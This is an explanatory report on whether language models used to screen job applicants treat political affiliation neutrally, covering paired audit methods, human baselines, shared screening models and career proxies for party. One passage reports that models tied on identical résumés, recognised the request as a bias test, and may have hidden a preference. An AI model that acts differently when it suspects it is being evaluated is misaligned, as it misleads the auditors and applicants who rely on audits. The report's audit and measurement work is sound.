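# Political neutrality in language models that make high-stakes decisions such as hiring

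## How language models judge applicants and where politics can enter

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to instructions. Employers and public bodies use these models to score, rank and shortlist people, most often job applicants. Political neutrality here means, roughly, that politics does not improperly affect who gets chosen. People disagree about what counts as improper, including when an applicant's politics is relevant to a job and whether neutrality means ignoring politics or choosing people of all parties at similar rates.

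Governments and developers both ask for neutrality. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, an article for The Washington Post, that President Trump signed an executive order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make the default version of ChatGPT as neutral as possible. Altman was talking about a chatbot's answers. A chatbot can respond neutrally to a question about the death penalty by giving both sides of the argument, but a model with two applicants for one interview slot has to pick one of them.

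### The tasks and the people involved

An evaluator model is any language model that scores, compares, ranks or shortlists people or proposals. In hiring, the developer trains the model, and the employer writes its instructions and uses it to make decisions, sometimes through a vendor that sells hiring software. The applicant supplies the text the model evaluates and seldom sees the instructions.

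In the simplest task, the model scores one application. The employer might provide a job description, a résumé and a scale from 1 to 10, and interview everyone who scores at least 7. A small bias then matters only to applicants near the cut-off. It can matter more when the model chooses between two applicants. If the instructions forbid ties and refusals (a forced choice), even a very slight preference decides the outcome when the applicants are otherwise equal. Ranking extends this comparison to a pool of hundreds, so an applicant's place also depends on who else applied.

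A model that only summarises résumés can still influence hiring, because the recruiter decides after reading the summary instead of the résumé. The summary may describe the same job as "managed a staff of twelve" or as "political activist". Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, had four models summarise news articles on contested American issues with a Democratic slant, with a Republican slant, and with no instruction about slant. They then trained classifiers to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. The classifiers were less accurate with the Democratic set, so the default summaries were closer to it. The gap in accuracy reached about 9.5 percentage points on gun control. Those models are several generations old and the articles were already about politics, so the result is weak evidence about résumés today. It does show that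 a model's summaries can lean towards one party even when the instructions don't mention slant.

### The paired test

The standard method for testing whether a political detail changed a decision comes from research on race. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés and randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African American-sounding name. Because the names were random, the two groups of résumés were equally good on average, so any systematic difference in responses had to come from the name. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks.

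Their experiment also varied the quality of the résumés. According to J-PAL, a research network that summarises such trials, a better résumé raised callbacks by 30 percent for White-sounding names but brought no significant gain for Black-sounding ones. So bias can affect how much a better résumé helps an applicant, and a test that uses résumés of only one quality will miss this.

A changed detail may also signal more than the researcher intends. A name can suggest social class as well as race, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names. The problem is harder with politics because campaign work suggests experience organising volunteers and meeting deadlines as well as a political affiliation. The comparison résumé therefore needs an equally useful job with no party connection.

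A human employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so field experiments spread their variations over many résumés and employers. A language model retains nothing between separate sessions, so researchers can run a strict paired test by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed and comparing the decisions. They need to repeat each pair many times because a model's output can vary even when the input does not, but each run costs little.

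### Where politics can enter

Politics can reach a hiring decision through the applicant, the employer or the model.

An applicant can bring politics into the decision through a political cue, which is anything in the application that states or suggests their political views or party. For example, a candidate for a payroll job might list a summer on a Senate campaign.

An employer can introduce politics through its hiring criteria. For example, an environmental charity might tell the model to favour applicants committed to its mission, or a company might tell it to reject anyone who has worked for a particular party.

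The model's own political leanings are the hardest of these to see. Suppose the instructions for an office manager's job don't mention politics and ask the model to score each applicant's "judgement" out of ten. Because of associations it learned in training, the model could give a 6 to an applicant who volunteered for a gun-rights group and an 8 to an otherwise identical applicant who volunteered for a gun-control group.

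Each of these sources can produce the same rejection letter, but the remedies differ. An applicant can delete a line from an application, an employer can rewrite an instruction, and only the developer can retrain the model. The sources also combine. An employer who asks for "good cultural fit" without defining it has stated no political criterion, but the model's associations may supply the missing definition.

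### How people treat applicants' politics

People already discriminate by party when hiring, and their record is the baseline for judging models. In *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2014) sent three fictitious résumés of similar quality to each of 400 job listings over four months, in one heavily Republican and one heavily Democratic US county. One résumé mentioned work for a Republican presidential campaign, one mentioned work for a Democratic campaign, and one listed a trade organisation instead. The callback rates were as follows:

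| | Republican cue | No party cue | Democratic cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican county | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.1% |
| Democratic county | 7.7% | 9.6% | 10.1% |

The evidence here is stronger for a penalty for belonging to the local minority party than for a reward for belonging to the majority. In the Republican county, a Democrat had to send about 7.1 résumés for each callback and a Republican about 5.1. The fictitious applicants were all college-educated men with names that most people read as White, and both counties were fairly urban, so the gaps may differ in size for other applicants and places.

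Iyengar and Westwood, in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), found a much larger effect in a survey experiment. They told participants that a scholarship committee was deadlocked between two school leavers and asked them to pick the winner. They split the 1,021 participants between a party version and a race version. In the party version, one candidate had been president of the Young Republicans and the other of the Young Democrats. Each had a grade average of either 3.5 or 4.0. About 80 percent of Democrats and of Republicans chose the candidate from their own party. Grades had no significant effect. Democrats chose the Republican with probability 0.21 when the candidates' grades were equal and only 0.30 when the Republican's were better. In the race version, 56 percent of White participants chose the Black candidate.

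Much of the gap between the four-in-five result in the scholarship task and the few points' difference in callbacks may come from the studies' designs. Participants in the scholarship task had to choose one applicant and had nothing at stake, whereas an employer can call back all three applicants or none, and bears the consequences. The same caution applies to tests of models, because forced choices will tend to produce more extreme percentages than scoring does.

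In the newest field experiment, *Political discrimination in hiring*, Sinclair and Granberg (2026) sent 11,461 fictitious applications to Swedish employers after the 2022 election. Naming a party affiliation lowered the chance of a positive reply by about 2 percentage points. The penalty was similar for the left and right blocs, although on the right it came from the populist Sweden Democrats. Arab men, unlike the other groups, did better when they disclosed an affiliation. A test that compares only left-wing with right-wing applications will miss a penalty that falls equally on both, so it also needs an application that mentions no politics.

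People may discriminate against applicants from the other party because they dislike them or hold mistaken beliefs about them. Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024), in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, had 1,088 American partisans act as employers and state the highest wage they would pay workers for transcribing receipts. Participants earned more if they judged productivity correctly, but they still offered 7.5 percent less to members of the other party, a penalty nearly 80 percent as large as the premium they paid for a college degree. Telling half of them that the worker would really receive the wage made almost no difference, which suggests they were not trying to punish opponents. Both sides thought the other party's workers were about 7 percentage points less productive, but the workers' actual output did not support this belief. Hostility toward the other party also predicted the penalty,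 separately from these beliefs.

Mistaken beliefs of this kind matter especially for language models, because a model can reproduce a stereotype common in its training text without having any feelings about a party. The wording of the question may also matter. Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström's *Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, an experiment with 973 employed Americans, found that opposing politics had a small effect on ratings of competence, a moderate effect on hiring judgements and a large effect on warmth and willingness to cooperate. If models respond as people do, asking for a competence score will produce less political bias than asking who would be pleasant to work with.

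### What models say about politics, and what that leaves open

Most public argument about biased models concerns their answers in conversation, and two tests from 2026 seem to disagree. In June, Schaul put more than two dozen political questions to AI models for The Washington Post, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, according to figures in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company. It was 50 percent for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

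OpenAI said it could not replicate the result, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how people use its products. Gemini's answers covered both sides within the tight thirty-word limit nearly every time, so the limit alone does not explain one-sided answers.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write essays, speeches, letters and posts about 107 policy proposals from around the 2026 Swedish election, which yielded 148,302 responses. Another model classified each text on a five-step scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it. The researchers compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to every model, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok's positions on migration, crime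 and gender were well to the right of the other models' positions.

Chalmers University of Technology's October announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), places most models near the centre of Swedish politics. That is a fair reading, but the scoring method makes this result somewhat more likely. The scale runs from −2 to +2, and the parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every proposal would score 0 throughout and stand between 1 and 2 points from every party, closest to the one with the mildest positions. The measured average distances all fall between 1.45 and 1.92. OpenAI's model, the most one-sided in the American test, mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 Swedish proposals.

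The two results can both be right because the tests differed. One classified very short answers as left or right in American terms, while the other measured longer Swedish texts against a multiparty system. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They also warn against treating such patterns as direct evidence of an ideology inside the model.

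A model's political answers are an even less certain guide to its hiring decisions. A model may argue for higher taxes whenever someone asks and still score a bookkeeper on bookkeeping. Partisanship doesn't always have much effect on people's decisions either. Everyone in the wage experiment by Abel and colleagues was a declared Democrat or Republican, yet the penalty was 17 percent among those who said they focused on workers' politics and under 3 percent among the rest. Instructions can also override a model's default. When the Swedish researchers told the models to argue against a proposal, the models did so at least 97 percent of the time. An employer's instruction to score payroll experience might override a political leaning just as thoroughly, but an instruction to score something as vague as "judgement" might not.

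Balanced answers to political questions also do not show that a model judges applicants neutrally. A developer can train a model to give both sides on abortion without changing how it scores a résumé that mentions an anti-abortion charity. Only tests of a model's decisions can show whether those decisions are neutral. Some tests now do this by comparing a model's decisions on paired cases that differ only in party cues.

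### One model, many employers

A language model can screen applicants for hundreds of employers at once, so any leaning it has affects the screening at all of them, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants he or she reviews.

The best evidence on shared screening comes from a technology older than language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records from pymetrics, a vendor whose algorithms screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game play of at least 50 current employees, and the model labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers typically rejected those without a recommendation. In 42 cases, different companies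 used the same model.

The researchers measured how often applicants were rejected from every position they applied to. If employers decided independently, the chance of rejection from all of *k* positions would be the product of the rejection rates, *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ. The average rate was 41.8 percent, so roughly 3 percent of people who applied to four positions should have been rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10 percent. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendations, which is also more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies, and found that those rejections closely matched the rate expected from independent decisions.

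Pooled figures can also hide bias. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. This gap passes the usual American test, which flags a group whose rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants. An auditor who looked only at the total could likewise miss a political leaning if a model favoured progressives for teaching jobs and conservatives for security jobs.

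The study measured race, and its algorithms scored games. Nobody has comparable records for language models and party affiliation. The pattern should carry over at least in part, because a model shared by several employers applies the same associations to an applicant's résumé each time. Employers will give the model different instructions, which should weaken the correlation between their decisions, but pymetrics also built most of its models for particular clients, and the rejections still clustered.

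*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, even if all use the same algorithm, because the first firm hires its favourite and the runner-up may then be the next firm's first choice. This applies when a model ranks applicants against each other, but not when it rejects everyone below a fixed cut-off, because an applicant's score does not rise when rivals find jobs. The paper also grants that a single algorithm is far more likely to be biased against a given group than many different algorithms are to all share that bias. An applicant whom one model marks down for a party membership may therefore do better with an employer that uses a different model, but would meet the same bias everywhere if every employer used the same model.

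## The same decision when only the political detail changes

The most direct meaning of neutrality for a model that chooses between people is equal treatment: the decision on an application should stay the same when only the applicant's politics changes. Write *x* for everything in the application except the political cue, D and R for a Democratic and a Republican cue, and *f* for the model's decision, which is 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. Equal treatment requires that

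*f*(*x*, D) = *f*(*x*, R).

A paired test checks this equation directly. The auditor still has to decide whether it must hold for every applicant or only on average, since a model can pass on average and still fail for individual applicants.

### Every applicant, or applicants on average

The individual version requires the equation to hold for every *x*, so no applicant would have received a different answer as a supporter of the other party. The average version requires only that, over many applications, the model grants interviews at the same rate with either cue. A model that satisfies the individual version also satisfies the average one, but a model can satisfy the average version alone if decisions that favour Democrats cancel out decisions that favour Republicans.

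Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés to a model twice, once with each cue, and gets these results:

| | Interview as a Republican | Rejection as a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Interview as a Democrat | 310 | 90 |
| Rejection as a Democrat | 70 | 530 |

The model accepts 400 résumés in their Democratic version and 380 in their Republican version, a gap of 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It sets aside the 840 résumés that got the same answer twice and checks whether the other 160 split evenly:

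(90 − 70)² / (90 + 70) = 400 / 160 = 2.5.

The statistic is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the conventional 5 percent level, so the auditor has no good evidence of a partisan lean on average. Yet the model gave different answers to the two versions of 160 résumés, or 16 percent.

The total can hide gaps in particular jobs, as with the pooled pymetrics figures. Suppose half of the résumés were for teaching jobs, and these accounted for 75 of the 90 Democrat-only acceptances but only 10 of the 70 Republican-only ones. Democrats would then have a 13-point advantage in teaching, and Republicans a 9-point advantage in the other jobs. Both gaps would be far too large to be due to chance.

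### Separating politics from chance

Those 160 decisions may have changed by chance rather than because of politics, since a model can give different answers to an identical résumé on different runs. Suppose a model ignores politics completely. It accepts 230 of the 1,000 résumés every time, rejects 450 every time, and has a 50% chance of accepting each of the remaining 320 on any run. On average, two runs would disagree on 160 of those 320 and both accept another 80, bringing the number of résumés accepted twice to 310. This model would give nearly the same table as the one above, except that the changed decisions would split 80 and 80 on average instead of 90 and 70.

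A model that always gives the same answer to the same résumé would also produce that table if party decided 160 of its outcomes. The auditor can tell the two models apart by submitting each version ten times. The model that ignores politics will accept a borderline résumé about five times whichever party it mentions, while the partisan model will accept it all ten times with one party and never with the other.

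There is an exact way to make this comparison. Let *p*(D) and *p*(R) be the chances that the model accepts a given résumé with each cue. For a model with any randomness, the sensible form of the individual version is that these two chances are equal for every résumé. A Democratic run and a Republican run disagree with probability *p*(D)(1 − *p*(R)) + *p*(R)(1 − *p*(D)). Two runs of the same version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-version rates from the mixed rate leaves

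(*p*(D) − *p*(R))².

If 16 percent of mixed pairs disagree but only 12 percent of identical pairs do, the average squared difference is 0.04. Its square root is 0.2, so changing the party typically moves an applicant's chance of an interview up or down by about 20 percentage points. If identical pairs also disagree 16 percent of the time, changing the party has no effect.

Some hiring audits now include such a check. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a study of gender and race cues, includes a small baseline of repeated prompts. But any edit to a résumé, political or not, can change a model's answer. A careful audit therefore also makes a harmless edit, such as replacing one hobby with another, and counts how many decisions change.

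Many auditors instead set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This makes answers steadier, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that it doesn't make them fully repeatable, because two of the services they used added randomness that they could not switch off. A temperature of zero can also exaggerate a small effect. A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability and "no" 49% will then accept every time, so a cue that shifts those probabilities by two points can make it reject every time.

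### The 2023 test of party cues

The main test of party cues in hiring is three years old, and its models are long out of date. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) took 334 anonymised résumés from people in information technology, teaching and construction. They made four copies of each, with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They added a sentence to some copies saying the applicant was "proud to actively support" the Democratic or the Republican Party through volunteer work. They then asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's first Claude model, at temperature zero, to answer yes or no to whether each résumé was appropriate for a job category.

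The researchers looked only at résumés that belonged to the category in question, such as teachers' résumés for teaching, because a model should answer "yes" to these. They compared how often each model accepted the Democratic and Republican versions, and flagged any gap larger than 15 percent of the higher rate. For example, if a model accepted 80 percent of the Democratic versions, they would flag it for accepting fewer than 68 percent of the Republican ones. They also tested each gap for statistical significance.

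Claude favoured Democrats and marked down pregnant women and women who had taken maternity leave. Across these three kinds of detail, most of its gaps passed the threshold and many exceeded 30 percent. GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats only for teaching jobs, where the gap was 30 percent. Bard treated the two parties almost identically. None of the three models showed a detectable gap by race or gender. The researchers thought this might reflect developers' efforts to remove the most obvious biases.

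Claude was also much less accurate than the other two models, classifying 68 percent of résumés correctly against about 94 percent for each of the others. A model that is unsure about many résumés makes more decisions that an irrelevant sentence could change, so some of Claude's gap may reflect generally weak judgement as well as a political lean. Bard's result is more relevant to whether equal treatment is achievable, because Bard could read the party sentence and was still the most accurate model.

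Veldanda and colleagues measured only whether the two parties were treated equally on average. Their significance test, Fisher's exact test, treats the Democratic and Republican résumés as two separate groups, so it ignores the pairing and doesn't count individual decisions that changed. They also compared Democrats with Republicans, not with applicants who mentioned no party, so the gaps don't show whether Claude rewarded Democrats or penalised Republicans. Real applicants seldom state their party on a résumé, but the researchers described the experiment as a stress test and pointed out that an employer's system might pick up the same information from social media.

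They then asked each model to summarise the résumés and to judge the summaries. The political gaps were smaller, and none was statistically significant. This may be because the summaries often left out the party. GPT-3.5 kept it in at most 13 percent of cases, and Claude in 18 to 38 percent. The researchers still found little sign of bias in the summaries that kept the sensitive details, and suggested that a summary makes it easier for the model to attend to what matters for the job. That may be right, but these subsets were small. For one group, GPT-3.5 kept the party in only 2 of 120 summaries, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

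Researchers have barely followed this up. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reviews earlier hiring audits, and the only one it cites on political affiliation is the 2023 study. Keita and colleagues' November 2026 table of selected earlier audits covers names, gender, nationality and disability, but no political cues. There seems to be no published paired test of party cues in hiring on any current model, so claims that today's models do or don't favour applicants from one party rest on indirect evidence.

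### Attitudes to AI

The closest recent evidence concerns opinions about AI rather than politics. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether evaluator models prefer applicants who trust AI. They started with 566 real résumés that contained a self-introduction and no mention of AI, and had a model rewrite each introduction in four ways. One version expressed confidence in AI. A sceptical version showed familiarity with AI but stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge of decisions. A neutral version described practical use of AI without taking a stance, and a generalist version did not mention AI. The rest of the résumé stayed the same.

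Seven models then compared the versions two at a time. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They scored each pair as one version's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of their comparisons, so 0 means no preference and 100 means that version always wins.

Every model ranked the sceptical version below each of the other three. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one by a score of 81, or about nine wins in ten if there were no ties. Even the generalist version beat the sceptical one, by margins from 6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 62 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models disagreed on whether the trusting version was better than the neutral one. GPT-4o favoured the trusting version by 37, but Gemini 3 Flash favoured the neutral one by 34.

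Mao and colleagues wrote the sceptical introductions in a constructive, professional tone, so hostile wording can't explain the penalty. But attitude may not have been the only thing that changed. A paragraph about verification and oversight describes a way of working as well as an opinion, and the models often justified their choices by calling the other applicant more "efficient" or "strategic". Comparing otherwise identical résumés also makes the effect look as large as possible. When the researchers paired different people from the same field, differences in qualifications limited the effect of the stance.

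They also simulated company boards, with GPT-4o playing members who held each attitude. The trusting boards approved 86.5 percent of proposals that contained a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9 percent for the sceptical boards, and both approved nearly all the sound ones. This suggests that the models were screening out a useful trait, but it is weak evidence about real people because a model told to be sceptical will reject more proposals.

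These results show that recent models respond strongly to an applicant's opinions, even though studies of models from the same generation often find that changing the applicant's name has only a slight effect. Because the opinions concerned trust in AI rather than party politics, the results cannot predict which party a model would favour.

### Why audits disagree

Audits of race and gender are far more common than audits of politics, but their results conflict. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models, but much of it seems to come from how the auditors asked the question. Anyone who tests the effect of party cues will face the same problems.

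The simplest confound is the order of the applicants. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, making about 30,000 decisions. The models picked the first-listed applicant 63.5 percent of the time. An auditor who always listed the Democrat first could therefore find a 27-point advantage for Democrats in a model that ignored party. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and average the results, but this can hide a serious fault, because a model that always chose the first applicant would score as perfectly neutral.

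The result also depends on whether the model judges applicants together or one at a time. Women won 56.9 percent of Rozado's paired choices, and all 22 models favoured them. When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible. Rounding can explain part of this. If a model would rate one applicant 8.1 and the other 7.9, both get an 8 when it has to answer in whole numbers, but the first wins whenever it has to choose between them. A small political leaning would likewise show up in paired choices but not in rounded scores.

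Lukk found that the format could reverse the direction of bias. He had 14 models judge requests for charitable aid that varied the claimant's race and gender. The models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

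The newer result is reassuring about names in hiring, but Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so they could not rule out that forcing the models to rank everyone caused some of the earlier reversal. Names are also a faint signal, and developers have had years to train against it. A sentence about an applicant's party is much more explicit, and developers may have paid it less attention.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) found that the gap in selection rates between ethnic groups depended on whether models could declare a tie. They gave nine models pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests, which hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. When ties were forbidden, the models selected one group at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo comparison group, far below the four-fifths threshold. A split of 28 to 72 would give about that ratio. When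 ties were permitted, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 percent of the time, and the gap disappeared. When the models scored each résumé out of 100, background made a difference of less than 0.13 points.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because it came from the test format and the models' tendency to pick whichever résumé came first. The ratio is certainly misleading as a description of how the models rate the groups. But some employers do make a model choose, and an applicant rejected by a meaningless tie-break still loses the interview. Whether a forced-choice result counts as an artefact therefore depends on how the employer will use the model. If the deployed system can return a tie and leave the choice to a person or a lottery, the audit should allow ties too. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) goes further and counts it as an error when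 a model picks either of two equally qualified applicants instead of abstaining.

Permitting ties creates its own problem, because the model may realise it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed their models one résumé under several names, the models tied every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They also tied every time, and suspected a test just as often, when the résumés differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. So the models may have been hiding a preference, or they may simply have noticed that the résumés were otherwise the same. In Lukk's study, racial gaps in the amount of money awarded were three to four times larger when the requests varied enough to disguise their purpose.

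This suggests that political audits should mix the paired versions into a varied pool of applicants, so that no single prompt contains two copies of one résumé with only the party changed. The auditor must then ensure that each party appears equally often on strong and weak applications. Vohra and Ravikiran did not balance the applications this way in one side test, where Black-sounding names seemed to do markedly worse, with a gap of 0.32. Those names had been placed on different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the applications were held constant.

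Bias can also depend on how realistic the prompt is. Karvonen and Marks found minimal race and gender gaps with simple prompts, but the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points when they added a company's name and culture or told the model to accept only the top tenth of applicants, even though the prompts warned against bias. The direction of the bias can also vary with the task. The models Rozado tested favoured women when choosing whom to hire, but the five models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for men. A party cue could likewise affect the salary offer without changing the shortlist.

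An audit that finds no bias is informative only if it could have detected bias had there been any. According to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another résumé audit, studies rarely check this. One check is to ask the model to identify the applicant's background. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did so in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, and in most cases the models identified the intended race and gender more than 90 percent of the time. A political audit could ask the model which party the applicant supports. Another check is to plant a bias of known size in the results and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered a large planted gap almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest gaps from zero.

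### Hard examples

Even with a perfect test, the definition also runs into trouble when a political detail is relevant to the job. Suppose an applicant for a management job was president of the College Republicans, a student organisation. That reveals her party, but it also shows leadership experience. Equal treatment handles this fairly well because the model can still give her credit for leadership, as long as it would make the same decision if she had been president of the College Democrats.

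To separate the effect of party from the value of leadership, a test can use four versions of the résumé, with the applicant as president or ordinary member of the Republican or the Democratic group. Comparing the two presidents shows the effect of party, and comparing a president with a member of the same group shows the value of leadership. A comparison with an applicant who lists no organisation would mix the two effects. The four versions together also show whether leadership helps Republicans as much as it helps Democrats. Keita and colleagues used a similar design to separate the effect of names and pronouns from that of gendered descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where they could detect an effect of the name and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap.

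Some people will object that the swap changes more than the party. Leading the Republicans on a very left-wing campus may take more nerve than leading the Democrats there, and nerve is useful in a manager. Under equal treatment, the model must not act on that inference even where it is true, so it loses some accuracy. The argument for accepting this loss is that people can find a plausible explanation based on character for almost any political stereotype, and a model that may use the sound explanations will also use false ones.

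Members of extremist groups pose a different problem. To cover more than two parties, the definition needs a set of cues, *C*, and the requirement becomes *f*(*x*, *c*) = *f*(*x*, *c*′) for any two cues in *C*. The definition doesn't specify which cues belong in the set. If *C* includes every political group, the model has to treat a member of a violent neo-Nazi organisation exactly as it treats a member of a mainstream party, which few employers would accept. If *C* includes only mainstream parties, the model may reject the neo-Nazi, but the requirement also allows it to either accept or reject a violent left-wing revolutionary. An employer who wants to exclude extremists needs a separate reason, such as what membership shows about a person's conduct, and has to apply it to groups on both sides.

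Where to draw the border of *C* is itself a political question. In the Swedish field experiment, the right-wing applicants whom employers penalized were supporters of the Sweden Democrats, a party with seats in parliament. Whether those employers violated equal treatment depends on whether supporting that party counts as an ordinary political choice or as something an employer may reasonably avoid.

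An auditor's choice of cues can also affect whether an audit finds bias. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which tests models as labellers of political statements, builds on an Austrian experiment with human coders. The coders rated identical statements more favourably with a Green label and less favourably with a label from the far-right Freedom Party. Labels from the two centrist parties had no effect, so an experiment with only those two would have found no bias. Pan and Zhang (2022), in *Does ideology influence hiring in China?*, found that Chinese firms penalised applicants who supported Western democracy but did not reward those who conformed to the regime's ideology, so a test of the conformist cue alone would have missed the discrimination.

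Cues for the two parties may also differ in prestige. A speechwriting internship with a Republican senator is a better qualification than a summer of delivering leaflets for the local Democrats, so a model can reasonably rate it higher. Auditors can avoid such an obvious mismatch, but few real organisations have an exact counterpart on the other side. One solution is to use several pairs, with the Republican item more prestigious in some and the Democratic item in others, and check whether the model's ratings follow prestige or party. Auditors can also invent organisations with matching names, but these lack the associations that real names carry.

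Someone also has to judge which positions are equally prestigious. Suppose a model rates a fellowship at a conservative think tank below one at a liberal think tank, so the auditor matches the conservative fellowship with a less prestigious liberal post that the model rates equally. The two résumés may then get the same score, making the model appear neutral. But if political bias caused the model's lower rating of the conservative think tank, the matching has hidden the bias the audit was meant to find. Ratings from employers in the field, or from a panel with members of both parties, are a safer basis for the match, though the panel may disagree about which institutions deserve their reputations.

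## Indirect signs of politics and equal selection rates

A model that isn't given an applicant's party passes the paired test automatically, because the auditor has no party label to change. It can still favour one side, because the rest of the application usually includes proxies, details that are not political in themselves but correlate with politics. For example, a model that marks down graduates of conservative colleges will still do so after someone deletes any mention of the College Republicans from their applications.

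### Careers as clues to party

Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, matched public LinkedIn profiles to voter records and so obtained the careers and party registrations of 34.5 million Americans. For each college, employer and so on, they subtracted the percentage of Democrats from the percentage of Republicans. The standard deviation of these gaps shows how strongly a type of detail separates the parties:

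| Detail | Standard deviation (points) | Leans Democratic | Leans Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 21 | UC Santa Cruz | Brigham Young University, Idaho |
| Employer | 19 | Google | Boeing |
| Industry | 15 | Mental health care | Oil and energy |
| Major | 15 | Drama | Finance |
| Occupation | 12 | Social workers | Real estate brokers |

The figure for counties was 25, so a graduate's college predicts their party nearly as well as their home county does. Much of the college effect is geographic, but a third of the variance remained after the researchers accounted for where graduates live and their age, race and gender.

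Past employers can be just as revealing. About two-thirds of workers in coal mining and gas pipelines are Republican, compared with a quarter in museums and environmental groups, according to Michigan Ross' *Check politics at the door?*, a business school's summary of a 2026 study. *VRscores* provides a public dataset in which anyone can look up the political lean of more than 534,000 employers. But deleting employers' names from a résumé would remove less information than these figures suggest. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026), Democrats' colleagues are on average more Democratic than Republicans' colleagues, by 11.7 percentage points. The gap falls to 2.9 points after controlling for place, industry and occupation, all of which the résumé would still show.

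Church work is another likely proxy for political affiliation. Deseret News (2025) reports that, in data from 13 states, Christian organisations, construction and extraction were the only industries with more registered Republicans than Democrats. A job as a union organiser probably suggests a Democrat. What one clue suggests can depend on others, though. Youth work at a historically Black church, for example, suggests a Democrat more than a Republican.

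Several weak clues together can be strong evidence of an applicant's politics. Suppose an applicant pool is half Democratic and half Republican, and each of three details is twice as common among Democrats. If the details are independent within each party, the odds that someone with all three is a Democrat are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. With one detail deleted, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Real details overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but the overlap is far from complete. Chinoy and Koenen found that college and major left about 60 percent of the partisan variance across occupations unexplained, even after they accounted for place and demographics.

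There is less evidence on pronouns. Many American readers probably take "she/her" beside a name as a sign of left-leaning politics, but the audit by Keita and colleagues cannot show whether models do. Every résumé in the audit listed pronouns, so it measured the effect of gender rather than the effect of listing pronouns.

### What models can infer from ordinary writing

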